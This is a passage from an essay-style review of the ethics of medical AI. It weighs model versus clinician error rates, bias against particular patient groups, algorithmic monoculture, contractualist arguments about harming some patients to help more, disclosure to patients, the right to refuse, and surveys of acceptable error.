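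*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in primary care. Five AI systems all gave a wrong first diagnosis in eight of 150 cases, and in seven of those eight every physician was wrong too, so asking a physician to check the AI would have corrected at most one. The cases that everyone got wrong may be very hard, or their official answers may be disputable.

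A second language model may be a worse check on the first than a physician would be. Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong.

### Errors that fall on one group

Model-only errors may be concentrated among certain patients. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients in the running example belong to a minority, and that 20 of the 45 model-only errors but only five of the 80 clinician-only errors involve them. Switching to the model would then cause 15 more errors in the minority and 50 fewer among everyone else, so the clinic would still make 35 fewer errors in total.

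Sometimes the model's errors are concentrated in patients with a particular medical feature, such as a small tumour. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the humans missed. Kühl and colleagues also found that the AI caught fewer tumours of up to 10 mm than the first readers did, but more of those between 21 and 50 mm. If this pattern holds generally, some of the women whose cancers only the AI misses have more time for a later examination to find them, so a miss by the AI alone would be less harmful on average than a miss by clinicians alone. Neither study followed the women's health to test this.

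The concentration can also be social. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of models that regulators had approved or clinics were already using. Converted from accuracy, the average error rates were as follows:

| Patients | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.3% | 22.2% |
| Same setting as the model's development | 17.1% | 22.7% |
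| A different country or city | 25.9% | 23.7% |
| White and Asian | 18.0% | 21.9% |
| Black and multiracial | 20.3% | 20.8% |
| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 18.4% | 22.5% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 23.3% | 17.8% |

The models' overall lead comes from the groups that supplied most of the data. In the other groups, the difference between models and clinicians is not statistically significant, but these comparisons are weak. Fewer than 5% of the patient samples came from lower-middle-income countries, and none came from low-income ones. Where a study did not report race, the reviewers inferred it from the country. The lead is smaller in these groups partly because clinicians made fewer errors in some of them. The review suggests that a hospital serving patients unlike those in the development data should not count on the advertised advantage.

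Stronger evidence of a gap comes from comparing a model with radiologists on the same images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, using a chest X-ray model that detected three abnormalities about as accurately as the radiologists, or better. For all three, the rate of missed diagnoses varied more between groups of patients for the model than for the radiologists. On a larger set of X-rays, the model wrongly cleared women, younger adults and Black patients more often than others, and Black women more often still.

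Groups with more missed diagnoses tended to have fewer false alarms, so part of the difference in missed diagnoses may come from applying one cut-off to everyone. A hospital could lower the cut-off for those groups, though this would also cause more false alarms among them.

A language model's answer can change with the patient's stated race or sex even when nothing else about the case does. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* presented 286 cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's race and sex. Plain prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy, and Black patients were the less accurately diagnosed group more often than any other. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, they found no significant differences, so a hospital may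 be able to reduce this kind of error just by changing the prompt.

False alarms can also be more common in some groups of patients than in others. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* gives figures for cancer-free mammograms of patients with a marker clip from an earlier biopsy. These figures imply that the tool raised a false alarm in about 6% of examinations of White patients and 10% of examinations of other patients.

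A study that finds no such gap may have been too small to detect one. Kelly and colleagues saw no systematic disadvantage for any group, but their data included only 21 cancers in women of mixed ethnicity. They estimate that a firm answer requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their two-month trial run at 12 sites yielded 73 cancers in all.

### The same fault in every hospital

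Clinicians err partly for reasons that vary from one to the next, such as being tired or having just seen a similar case, so a patient whom one doctor misjudges may do better with another. Zöller and colleagues found that pooling the lists of five physicians cut the share of missed diagnoses from 49% to 22%. A model, however, has the same faults wherever it is used. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) warns that when many institutions rely on the same model or data, the same people can face the same error at each of them.

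Warren and colleagues found that, on images from Siemens machines, pairing Google's mammography system with one human reader gave a sensitivity 5.7 percentage points lower than two human readers achieved. The comparison included only 35 cancers, so the difference may be due to chance. Siemens machines had produced only 0.9% of the images used to train the system, but they make up 16% of the machines in the English screening programme. If the difference is real, it would recur wherever women are screened on those machines, and a woman could not tell from the system's overall accuracy that her scan was affected.

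Wide use of a model also makes a fault harder for any one hospital to notice. If a fault in the newer Epic sepsis model harmed one patient a year at each of the 700 or so hospitals using it, each hospital would see only one unexplained case a year. To find the fault, hospitals would have to pool their records of errors.

When a model repeats the same error, a single correction can reach every patient, and faster than a whole profession could be retrained. In the trial run by Kelly and colleagues, the AI at first flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service for recall, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. The researchers attributed this partly to newer X-ray machines. They changed the cut-off after about two weeks, and the AI's figure fell to 6.7%.

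Using several models would again spread the errors across different patients. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models often make conflicting predictions about the same person. Which patients a hospital newly fails therefore depends partly on which product it buys. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of decision-makers can do worse overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them individually. Their main examples are employers and lenders screening applicants, and the result does not automatically apply to hospitals, which don't compete for the healthiest patients. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that using many algorithms makes better use of information than using one, provided that the single algorithm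 is only as good as each of the many.

In medicine, the effect of a model's errors depends heavily on whether patients are assessed again. The model in the running example misses half of the ill patients. If a patient it missed goes to another hospital that uses the same model with the same information, it will miss them again. A different model that missed 55% of ill patients, with independent errors, would find 45% of those the first had missed. But patients who are assessed only once would do worse with the second model. And because language models tend to give the same wrong answers, a second model would actually find fewer than 45% of the patients the first had missed.

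## Whether it is right to harm some patients in order to help more

In the running example, switching from current practice to the model would spare 80 patients an error and expose 45 others to a new one. The case for switching goes like this:

1. Fewer or lighter harms are better than more or heavier ones.
2. Beforehand, nobody can tell any particular patient that he or she will lose by the switch.
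3. Each patient therefore has reason to prefer the model.
4. Refusing the model harms the patients it would have saved.
5. So the clinic should switch.

The first premise is hard to deny but, by the earlier arithmetic, it supports using the model only if a missed case is less than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed case is three times as bad, as assumed from here on, and each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the total harm per 1,000 patients is 210 units under current practice and 195 with the model.

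The third premise does not follow for everyone. A patient who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad has reason to prefer current practice, even if she knows nothing about how her own case will turn out. So may a patient who knows she is at unusual risk. The switch raises an ill patient's chance of a missed diagnosis by ten percentage points and lowers a healthy patient's chance of a false alarm by five. If those figures are the same at every level of risk, a patient whose chance of having the condition is r gains from the switch when

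r × 0.10 × 3 < (1 − r) × 0.05

which means when r is below one in seven, or about 14%. The average patient, at 10%, gains. A woman with a strong family history and a risk of 20% loses, and the clinic could tell her so in advance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* makes a related point about routine activities that are risky but beneficial, which do not break down into separate gambles with the same risk for each person.

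The clinic could deal with this by keeping current practice for patients at high risk. The objections that follow apply even to a model that improves every patient's prospects.

### "First, do no harm"

De Kok's *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm* observes that the maxim "first, do no harm" is central to medical ethics. Many people also believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, for example that pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull him out. On this view, a clinic may not injure some patients to rescue others, even if it rescues more than it injures.

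Suppose a disease will kill 100 of every million children. A vaccine would prevent all of those deaths but would kill ten other children who would otherwise have stayed well, and nobody can predict which ten. The vaccine cuts each child's risk of death from 100 in a million to ten in a million, and most parents would want it, but a strict ban on doing harm would rule it out. Even someone who thinks that killing a child is five times as bad as letting one die should accept the vaccine, because the ten deaths it causes would be as bad as letting 50 children die, and it prevents 100 deaths.

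Healthy Debate's *Vaccine risk vs. vaccine mandates* (2022), an opinion piece on COVID-19 vaccines and the heart inflammation they occasionally cause, argues that a rule against ever imposing risk overlooks the risks of inaction and would stop governments from doing almost anything. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried, 2015) similarly argues that principles that never allow harms to be added up across people work only in a few odd cases. Almost all ordinary conduct puts somebody at some risk, so these principles would forbid all action if applied to it.

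A prediction model is also less like the vaccine than it seems. When it misses a cancer, the disease does the harm and the clinic fails to prevent it. When a false alarm leads to needless surgery, the surgeon does the harm. The model in the running example halves false alarms but misses more cases, so it compares better with current practice if doing harm is worse than allowing it. If harm the clinic does counts double, the weighted totals are 300 for current practice and 240 for the model.

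The clinic probably owes its patients a good method, not the particular one that would have suited them in hindsight. The 25 ill patients whom only the model misses might object that the clinic did more than fail to help them, because it took away a clinician who would have found their disease. This objection has some force, but it would apply to any change of method, including replacing a poor surgeon with a better one who fails in different cases.

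The fourth premise needs a similar correction. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) suggests that denying patients a more accurate diagnostic tool may be better described as withholding a benefit than as harming them. If so, a clinic that refuses to use the model does not harm the 15 ill people only the model would find, but it still leaves them worse off than they could have been, which is enough for the argument.

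The maxim against doing harm still applies to harm that somebody could easily have avoided. Being better than current practice is therefore not enough to justify a model when a less harmful version is easy to make. De Kok discusses an American algorithm from Optum that chose patients for extra care and overlooked more than half of the Black patients with complex conditions. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) reports that when researchers used patients' health instead, many more people of colour qualified. One defence of such failures is that they are a regrettable part of progress, and that preventing them all in advance would delay tools that save lives. That defence does not justify a failure that was easy to avoid.

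### The duty to this patient

Doctors traditionally owe their loyalty to the patient in front of them, and that patient may not care that the clinic's average results have improved. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician cannot pass this responsibility to a tool, because a tool cannot make moral judgements.

Doctors do seem to have a duty to each individual patient, but that duty does not determine which method they should use. A doctor who cares only about the current patient, and knows nothing that sets that patient apart from the others, will want the method that gives the patient the best prospects. If the model improves every patient's prospects, the doctor will want to use the model. If the doctor knows something decisive about the patient, as in Meehl's case of the broken leg, the duty to the patient requires acting on it.

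The conflict is real when one patient bears the risk and another gets the benefit. Mainz and colleagues argue that a hospital may sometimes use an AI system that is less accurate than its clinicians, provided it is much cheaper or faster. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a cheap system that is slightly worse at diagnosing stomach cancer and spends the savings on better treatment for broken ankles, which are far more common. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would approve if the ankle patients gained enough in total. Many others would object to raising some people's risk of dying so that many could walk a little better. Mainz and colleagues do not take sides, because their argument also covers the easier case in which a hospital accepts more errors in mild diseases to improve care for severe ones. In either case, a doctor could not honestly tell a patient diagnosed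 by the cheaper system that it was chosen for her own good.

They also propose that an AI system should have to match the best clinician reasonably available. A patient cannot demand the country's best diagnostician, who has other patients and needs time off. But this standard can be stricter than requiring the system to beat current practice. If a hospital's doctors are poor and it could readily hire better ones, a model that only outperforms the current staff may not be good enough.

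### Complaints before and after the event

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism, an act is right only if it can be justified to everyone it affects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that the theory compares individual complaints and does not add them up. Given a choice between saving Ann's life and sparing any number of other people a mild headache, we should save Ann, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much. A contractualist would therefore not approve the switch simply because 80 is more than 45.

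It matters a great deal whether the complaints are those people have before the event, when they face only a risk, or afterwards, when some have suffered the harm. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
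- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify from their genes.

If complaints are judged after the event, Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 2, because some children will almost certainly die with Vaccine 2 and a dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Frick objects that no one would choose Vaccine 1 for a single child. In Rüger's version of the calculation, a healthy life for Ann is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The same is true for every other child, so doctors who choose Vaccine 2 can tell each family that they did what was best for their child. If they chose Vaccine 3, they could not say this to the families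 of the 1,000. Scanlon first judged complaints after the event but later changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

The two approaches also disagree about the running example. Before the event, a patient with an average risk has reason to prefer the model. After the event, the people with the strongest complaints are those whose disease was missed. Switching to the model would create 25 such complaints and remove 15. Scanlon lets numbers break a tie between equally strong complaints, so his view supports keeping current practice, however many healthy people the model would spare a false alarm. That conclusion is reasonable if a false alarm wastes an hour and a missed case leads to a death, but much less reasonable if a missed case is only three times as bad as a false alarm.

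Rüger's main objection to Frick concerns ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent but minor disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5, each hostage's prospects are

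shoot at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62

shoot at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52

Once the glass is painted over, Frick's approach requires you to let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box, and Rüger cannot see why the paint should make that right.

The clinic is in a similar position. A hundred of its patients are already ill, and the model is worse for them as a group than current practice is. The switch looks attractive to each patient partly because nobody yet knows who the hundred are. The argument survives this, since a patient choosing for herself would face the same uncertainty and could sensibly choose the model. But the reason for her uncertainty matters. Frick would allow doctors to use a vaccine that fails an unidentified group if identifying its members would be very expensive. A clinic that could cheaply find out who will be worse off, and chooses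 not to, cannot justify the switch in this way. The second premise should therefore say that nobody could, with reasonable effort, tell any patient that he or she will be worse off.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they face. Under this compromise, the clinic would consider both the newly missed diagnoses and the lower risk of a false alarm for all 1,000 patients, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

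### Named and statistical victims

People often spend far more to rescue a known person than to prevent one death among strangers. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is trapped underground. The money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and the money would lower each of the other miners' risk by only two percentage points.

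Rüger replies that this gives Jones priority because his death is certain, not because we know who he is. He adds that two is only the average number of future miners saved, and that the chance of saving at least two is about 60%. Frick himself thinks it might be right to leave Jones if there were 1,000 future miners and 20 expected deaths, but he has to appeal to principles outside contractualism to say so.

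A hospital might have to choose between a model that would cut the risk of death from 1% to 0.8% for 10,000 patients and intensive home care that would cut it from 60% to 20% for 25 others. The model would save 20 lives on average and the home care ten, but each of the 25 has a much stronger claim to help before anyone knows who would die. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew attention to this tension between saving the most people and helping those most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that judging people's complaints by their prospects before the outcome is known fits our intuitions in many such cases, but doubts that this approach can provide a complete ethics of risk.

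Once a model is in use, the patients it harms are easier to identify than those it helps. A family can discover that the software failed to flag their father, but a man whom a tired doctor would have sent home may never know that the software saved him. If a hospital withdraws the model after one terrible case, other patients will suffer from clinicians' errors that the model would have caught. The terrible case is a good reason to look for a fault, but harm to an identifiable patient does not count for more than harm to the others.

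### When the losers are a known group

Suppose a hospital can choose between two models, A and B. Like the model in the running example, each finds 50 of 100 ill patients and raises 45 false alarms, so they have the same net benefit at every threshold. A minority group makes up 100 of the 1,000 patients, and ten of them are ill. Model A works equally well for both groups, as current practice does. Model B finds 50 of the 90 ill patients in the majority but none of the ten in the minority. False alarms are equally common in both groups.

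The table shows the expected harm per 100 patients, counting a false alarm as one and a missed case as three.

| | Current practice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 21 | 19.5 | 34.5 |
| Everyone else | 21 | 19.5 | 17.8 |
| All patients | 21 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

The argument for switching works for Model A but fails for Model B, because the hospital can tell patients in the minority beforehand that the switch will probably make them worse off. These patients are in much the same position as the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help. Net benefit does not show this difference between the two models, so a hospital that looked only at it would have no reason to avoid Model B.

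The hospital could still use Model B for the majority and keep current practice for the minority. The average harm would then fall to about 18.2, lower than with either model alone, and nobody would have worse prospects than before. But the minority would get none of the improvement, and the hospital might lose interest in finding them something better. If it could afford both models, it should use Model A for the minority.

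Fairness may also justify giving up some total benefit. DataEthics' *Error handling in AI healthcare systems* describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's prioritarian view, which gives more weight to a person's gains and losses the worse off that person is. A prioritarian would prefer Model A to Model B even if Model B had a slightly higher net benefit. Heinrichs describes such a choice in American kidney transplantation. The original policy aimed to get the most years of healthy life from each kidney, which favoured recipients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Most donors were white, so people of colour received fewer transplants. A reformed policy gave less weight to matching, trading some years of healthy life for a fairer distribution.

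Neither kidney policy used race as a criterion. Leaving race out of a model likewise does not ensure that the model will behave like Model A, because other facts about patients can be correlated with race. Heinrichs therefore recommends measuring how a procedure affects different groups as well as checking that its criteria are acceptable. Without such measurements, a hospital using Model B might mistakenly believe that no patient could know beforehand that they would lose.

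### Errors that no competent clinician would make

*Trustworthy AI* uses the term "strange error" for a mistake that looks wildly wrong to anyone who knows the right answer and is caused by a feature of the data that people would not notice or would think irrelevant. In a well-known example, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. A medical system might mistake a brain tumour for meningitis because of an obscure pattern in a scan. Strange errors are less of a concern with yes-or-no flags, because a flag can be wrong in only one way.

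The paper compares a hypothetical oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases with an AI system that is right in 990. It argues that these scores do not settle which to believe when the two disagree. In an example it takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a man called Roger almost always recognises pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. Such a mistake would make people doubt that Roger knew what a cube was, however good his record.

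We can learn more from a strange error than from an ordinary one, because it suggests that the system relies on something other than the signs of disease. If so, its good record may not carry over to new patients. This is a reason to test the system more thoroughly and trust its published score less. But the strangeness doesn't make the error more harmful, since a missed tumour is equally dangerous whether the cause was an odd pattern in the scan or a doctor's tiredness.

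If further testing confirms the scores, choosing the oncologist over the AI system would avoid at most ten strange errors per 1,000 patients but add 50 ordinary ones. That would be worthwhile only if a strange error were more than five times as bad as an ordinary one. *Trustworthy AI* considers allowing only systems whose errors stay within some limit of strangeness, but says this would exclude some of the more accurate ones. Clinicians also make mistakes that a program would not, such as forgetting to look at a test result, and few people think those mistakes should count for more.

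People may still find a machine's mistakes harder to forgive than a human's, as *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* found in interviews in Sweden. One reason may be that often nobody is to blame. *Trustworthy AI* argues that engineers cannot foresee specific strange errors, though they are culpable if they test carelessly or hide the problem. It recommends compensating victims without first finding someone at fault. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* adds that it makes little sense to ask whether an error should have been "obvious" to a system that does not reason as a doctor does. Compensation would also partly answer the complaints of patients harmed by a policy that helps others, though it cannot undo a delayed diagnosis.

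### Whether to tell patients

Doctors must tell patients whatever a reasonable person would consider material to accepting treatment. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues note that doctors rarely mention older aids such as automatic readers of heart tracings, but that many patients say they would think differently about care guided by AI. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports their warning that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

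Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, denies that doctors have a general duty to disclose models that merely support their decisions. He argues that if a model is dangerous, the hospital should fix it or stop using it, and that telling patients only shifts responsibility onto them. Doctors, he notes, also draw on half-remembered lectures and their last 30 patients without saying so. He also argues that patients' preferences alone can't determine what doctors must disclose. Even if many patients in a homophobic society would refuse a gay doctor, doctors would have no duty to reveal their sexuality.

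Hatherley argues persuasively that disclosure cannot make a bad model acceptable. His comparison with prejudice works less well for a patient who objects to a model because of its errors. In the running example, the woman with a 20% risk has better prospects under current practice, and so does anyone who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Learning about the model could give them good reasons to change their decisions, which makes the information "material" in the ordinary sense. In response to a similar worry, Hatherley says that textbooks and doctors have built-in values too, and that a doctor can still discuss the options with the patient. That reply is weaker if the clinic acts on the model's flag without a doctor's judgement, a use he sets aside.

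How much doctors tell patients about a model should depend on what it does. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests that doctors need not mention software that corrects the grammar of a letter, but should disclose a risk estimate for the particular patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and that Italian law requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

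Patients also need to know how often the model is wrong and how that compares with the clinic's doctors. "The model is wrong about 95 patients in 1,000" could frighten someone who doesn't know that the doctors are wrong about 130, or falsely reassure someone whose main fear is a missed diagnosis. A more useful explanation would be that, of every 100 people with the condition, the model finds 50 and the doctors find 60, and that of every 900 without it, the model wrongly flags 45 and the doctors 90. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a conversation lasting 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says in a sentence that an AI system is assisting, spends half a minute on its limits and on any groups for whom it works less well, and asks the patient to explain these back. Patients who want more detail can look it up.

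### Whether patients may refuse

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning that involve AI. They base it on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as that a few companies will come to control diagnosis. Hatherley objects that this argument would justify too many rights of refusal, because patients have had rational concerns about many ways of organising health care without gaining a right to refuse them. Hospitals could also hardly keep separate scanners for patients who object to the software in the usual ones.

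Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish two demands a patient may make when refusing. She may ask the hospital not to use a language model on her case or send her records to an outside company, which is often easy to grant. Or she may ask for an equally good service without AI, which takes staff and money from other patients. Temsah and colleagues consider the second demand weaker, but point out that refusal can be rational for people the developers hardly tested the model on. Members of the minority facing Model B would be right to refuse it.

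The law gives patients less control than one might expect from these arguments. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that European patients' rights law contains no explicit right to refuse automated medical decisions. In Britain, patients can refuse treatment for any reason, but *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* says it is unclear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples.

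Where clinicians can still judge patients unaided, a clinic has a good reason to let patients choose between the model and a clinician's own judgment. As the earlier example of patients with different thresholds showed, the average net benefit is higher when each patient gets the method that suits their preferences, and patients who understood the figures could choose that method themselves. But where a hospital uses the model because it has no doctor to spare, a patient who refuses may get no assessment at all. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse means something only if there is a reasonable alternative. That alternative may also get worse over time, because clinicians who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to work without it, as Temsah and colleagues warn. A hospital that offers patients a choice should therefore keep measuring how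 well its clinicians do unaided, and give patients the current figures.

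## How much error patients and clinicians say they accept

A hospital has to decide whether to buy a model before it can offer patients the choice of using it. Surveys can give it a rough idea of how many errors people would tolerate. People usually demand fewer errors from a machine than from a clinician when researchers ask them for an acceptable error rate. They appear more willing to use a machine that makes mistakes when they have to choose between imperfect options.

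### Acceptable error rates

Much of the earlier research relied on volunteers from online panels. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) instead mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. About 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied.

One question described a nurse who assesses patients with chest pain. The nurse refers 84 of every 100 patients with a true emergency and 66 of every 100 who do not need a referral. Participants then gave the most patients they would let an AI system miss or refer needlessly. Physicians wanted the system to refer at least 95 of the 100 emergencies, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups wanted needless referrals to fall from 66 to 50. Their answers about sore throats and detecting heart attacks from heart tracings followed a similar pattern. Arvidsson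 and colleagues note that many existing systems fall short of these demands, though newer ones are getting closer.

The model in the running example would fail at once by this standard, because it misses more ill patients than current practice does.

No trial can prove that a system misses nobody. A system that missed none of 300 emergencies in a trial might still miss one in 100 in use. A system could also avoid misses by declaring everyone ill, but it would be useless, as Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. To choose a threshold, a clinic needs to know how many needless referrals people would accept to find one more emergency. The participants' answers do not show this, because they set their two limits separately.

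A smaller survey in Copenhagen followed a single mistake by a program that looks for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. The program got its first patient wrong when the radiology department at Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital started using it. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) admit that they were surprised by how sceptical this made them after almost a year of preparation. The program had erred in 13% of cases in an earlier test, so it had about a one-in-eight chance of getting the first patient wrong. The researchers' reaction resembles algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms people, especially after seeing it err.

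In February 2022 the team asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept from people and from AI in reading such X-rays. The 44 staff in the analysis, who included secretaries as well as radiologists, accepted an average of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. These averages leave out one person who would have accepted 30% from people and 80% from AI; with that person included, they are 11.7% and 8.4%. In a research setting, human readers had got 10% to 14% of such X-rays wrong, which is more than the staff would on average accept from AI.

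In 2024, Partridge, Janda and colleagues surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees, about 16% of those they invited (*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 2025). 52% wanted an AI system that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, a standard few of them could meet themselves. In a similar survey published in 2021, 63% wanted this. For a system that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma, 38% wanted the same accuracy, and about half would accept a system at least as accurate as the average dermatologist.

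The lower standard for screening makes sense, because the alternative may be a non-specialist working without help. The higher standard is harder to justify, because a system less accurate than the best dermatologist could still correct many other dermatologists if it makes different mistakes from theirs.

Some clinicians judge a system by how often it agrees with them, according to *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of qualitative research. A system that always agreed with them could never correct their errors. The review also found that some people thought AI should work "flawlessly", while some researchers distrusted any system that looked extremely accurate.

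### Choosing between imperfect options

Survey respondents can ask for a very low error rate without giving anything up. In a choice experiment, people choose between options that each have drawbacks, and researchers infer how much each feature matters from many such choices.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that they had a rash, which might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. An AI system would make the first diagnosis from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of possible visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits differed at random in how accurate the system was, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the system and what data its developers had used.

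Wadley, in *The algorithm will see you now?*, reports that a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit. The figure is actually 18.4 percentage points. People necessarily chose half of all the visits, so the published effects imply roughly these shares:

| Feature of the visit | How often people chose it |
|---|---|
| AI worse than a general practitioner | 31% |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | 50% |
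| AI about as good as a specialist | 56% |
| AI better than a specialist | 63% |
| No clinician present | 41% |
| Clinician present | 59% |
| No approval from the US Food and Drug Administration | 44% |
| Approval from the US Food and Drug Administration | 56% |

Performance had the largest effect, 32.5 percentage points from the worst system to the best. But few hospitals would consider a system that is worse than a general practitioner. Improving a system from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did. These results suggest that people would lean towards the weaker system with a clinician over the better one alone, if a hospital could afford only one of these options. That assumes the effects add together, which the experiment did not test.

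Every visit in the experiment involved AI, so the choices cannot show how many people would have preferred a clinician working alone. A rash is also fairly minor, and people might choose differently if they feared cancer.

Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, also cared a lot about having a second check. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, asked subscribers to a British charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of reading their eye scans. The options varied in whether a person or an AI system read the scan first, whether a person or an AI system checked it, how long the result took, and the error rate (5%, 10% or 20%). The ranking was difficult, and only 181 of the 374 respondents completed it.

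The researchers converted the rankings into scores, with higher scores for more desirable options. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% raised an option's average score by 1.79 points. Adding a check by a person raised it by 2.55, and a check by an AI system by 2.39. Whether a person or an AI system read the scan first made almost no difference to the average score, though opposing preferences may have cancelled out. Many comments favoured AI, but a minority insisted that humans should make decisions about humans.

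Adding up these scores implies that the patients would, on average, prefer a checked reading with a 20% error rate to an unchecked one with a 5% error rate. If the 20% is what remains after the check, they would be accepting four times as many errors in order to have the check. They may instead have assumed that the checker would catch most of the first reader's mistakes, in which case preferring the checked reading would be sensible. A hospital that asks patients about checking should therefore give them the error rate for the whole process, including the check.

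*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness, which usually meant accuracy, mattered most in 17 of 30 uses of AI. In others, people cared most about cost, how they would interact with the system, or who would be responsible for its decisions. Radiotherapy professionals in Australia would give up 111 minutes of saved time to keep accuracy from falling below its current level, and 32 minutes to have AI assist them rather than work autonomously.

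How important a feature looks depends on the range of options researchers offer. In one experiment Zhang and colleagues discuss, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while the time to a diagnosis ranged only from zero to 30 minutes. Most people would wait half an hour to avoid a 40% chance of a wrong diagnosis, but that is little evidence of whether they would wait a month for a slightly more accurate one. All the choices were hypothetical, and none of the studies compared them with what people did when they were ill.

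### Whether people resist a better machine

These experiments suggest that many people would use a machine if it were accurate enough. By contrast, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* that participants were less likely to use health care from a machine than from a person, and would pay less for it. The researchers attribute this to uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine is less able than a person to account for one's own characteristics and circumstances.

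Three of their experiments tested whether greater accuracy would overcome the resistance. Participants compared two providers on a seven-point scale, on which 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. The first provider was always a person. The second was another person for some participants and a computer for others, and it was equally accurate, slightly more accurate or much more accurate. When the second provider was a more accurate computer, the average ratings were as follows:

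| Task | Computer slightly more accurate | Computer much more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

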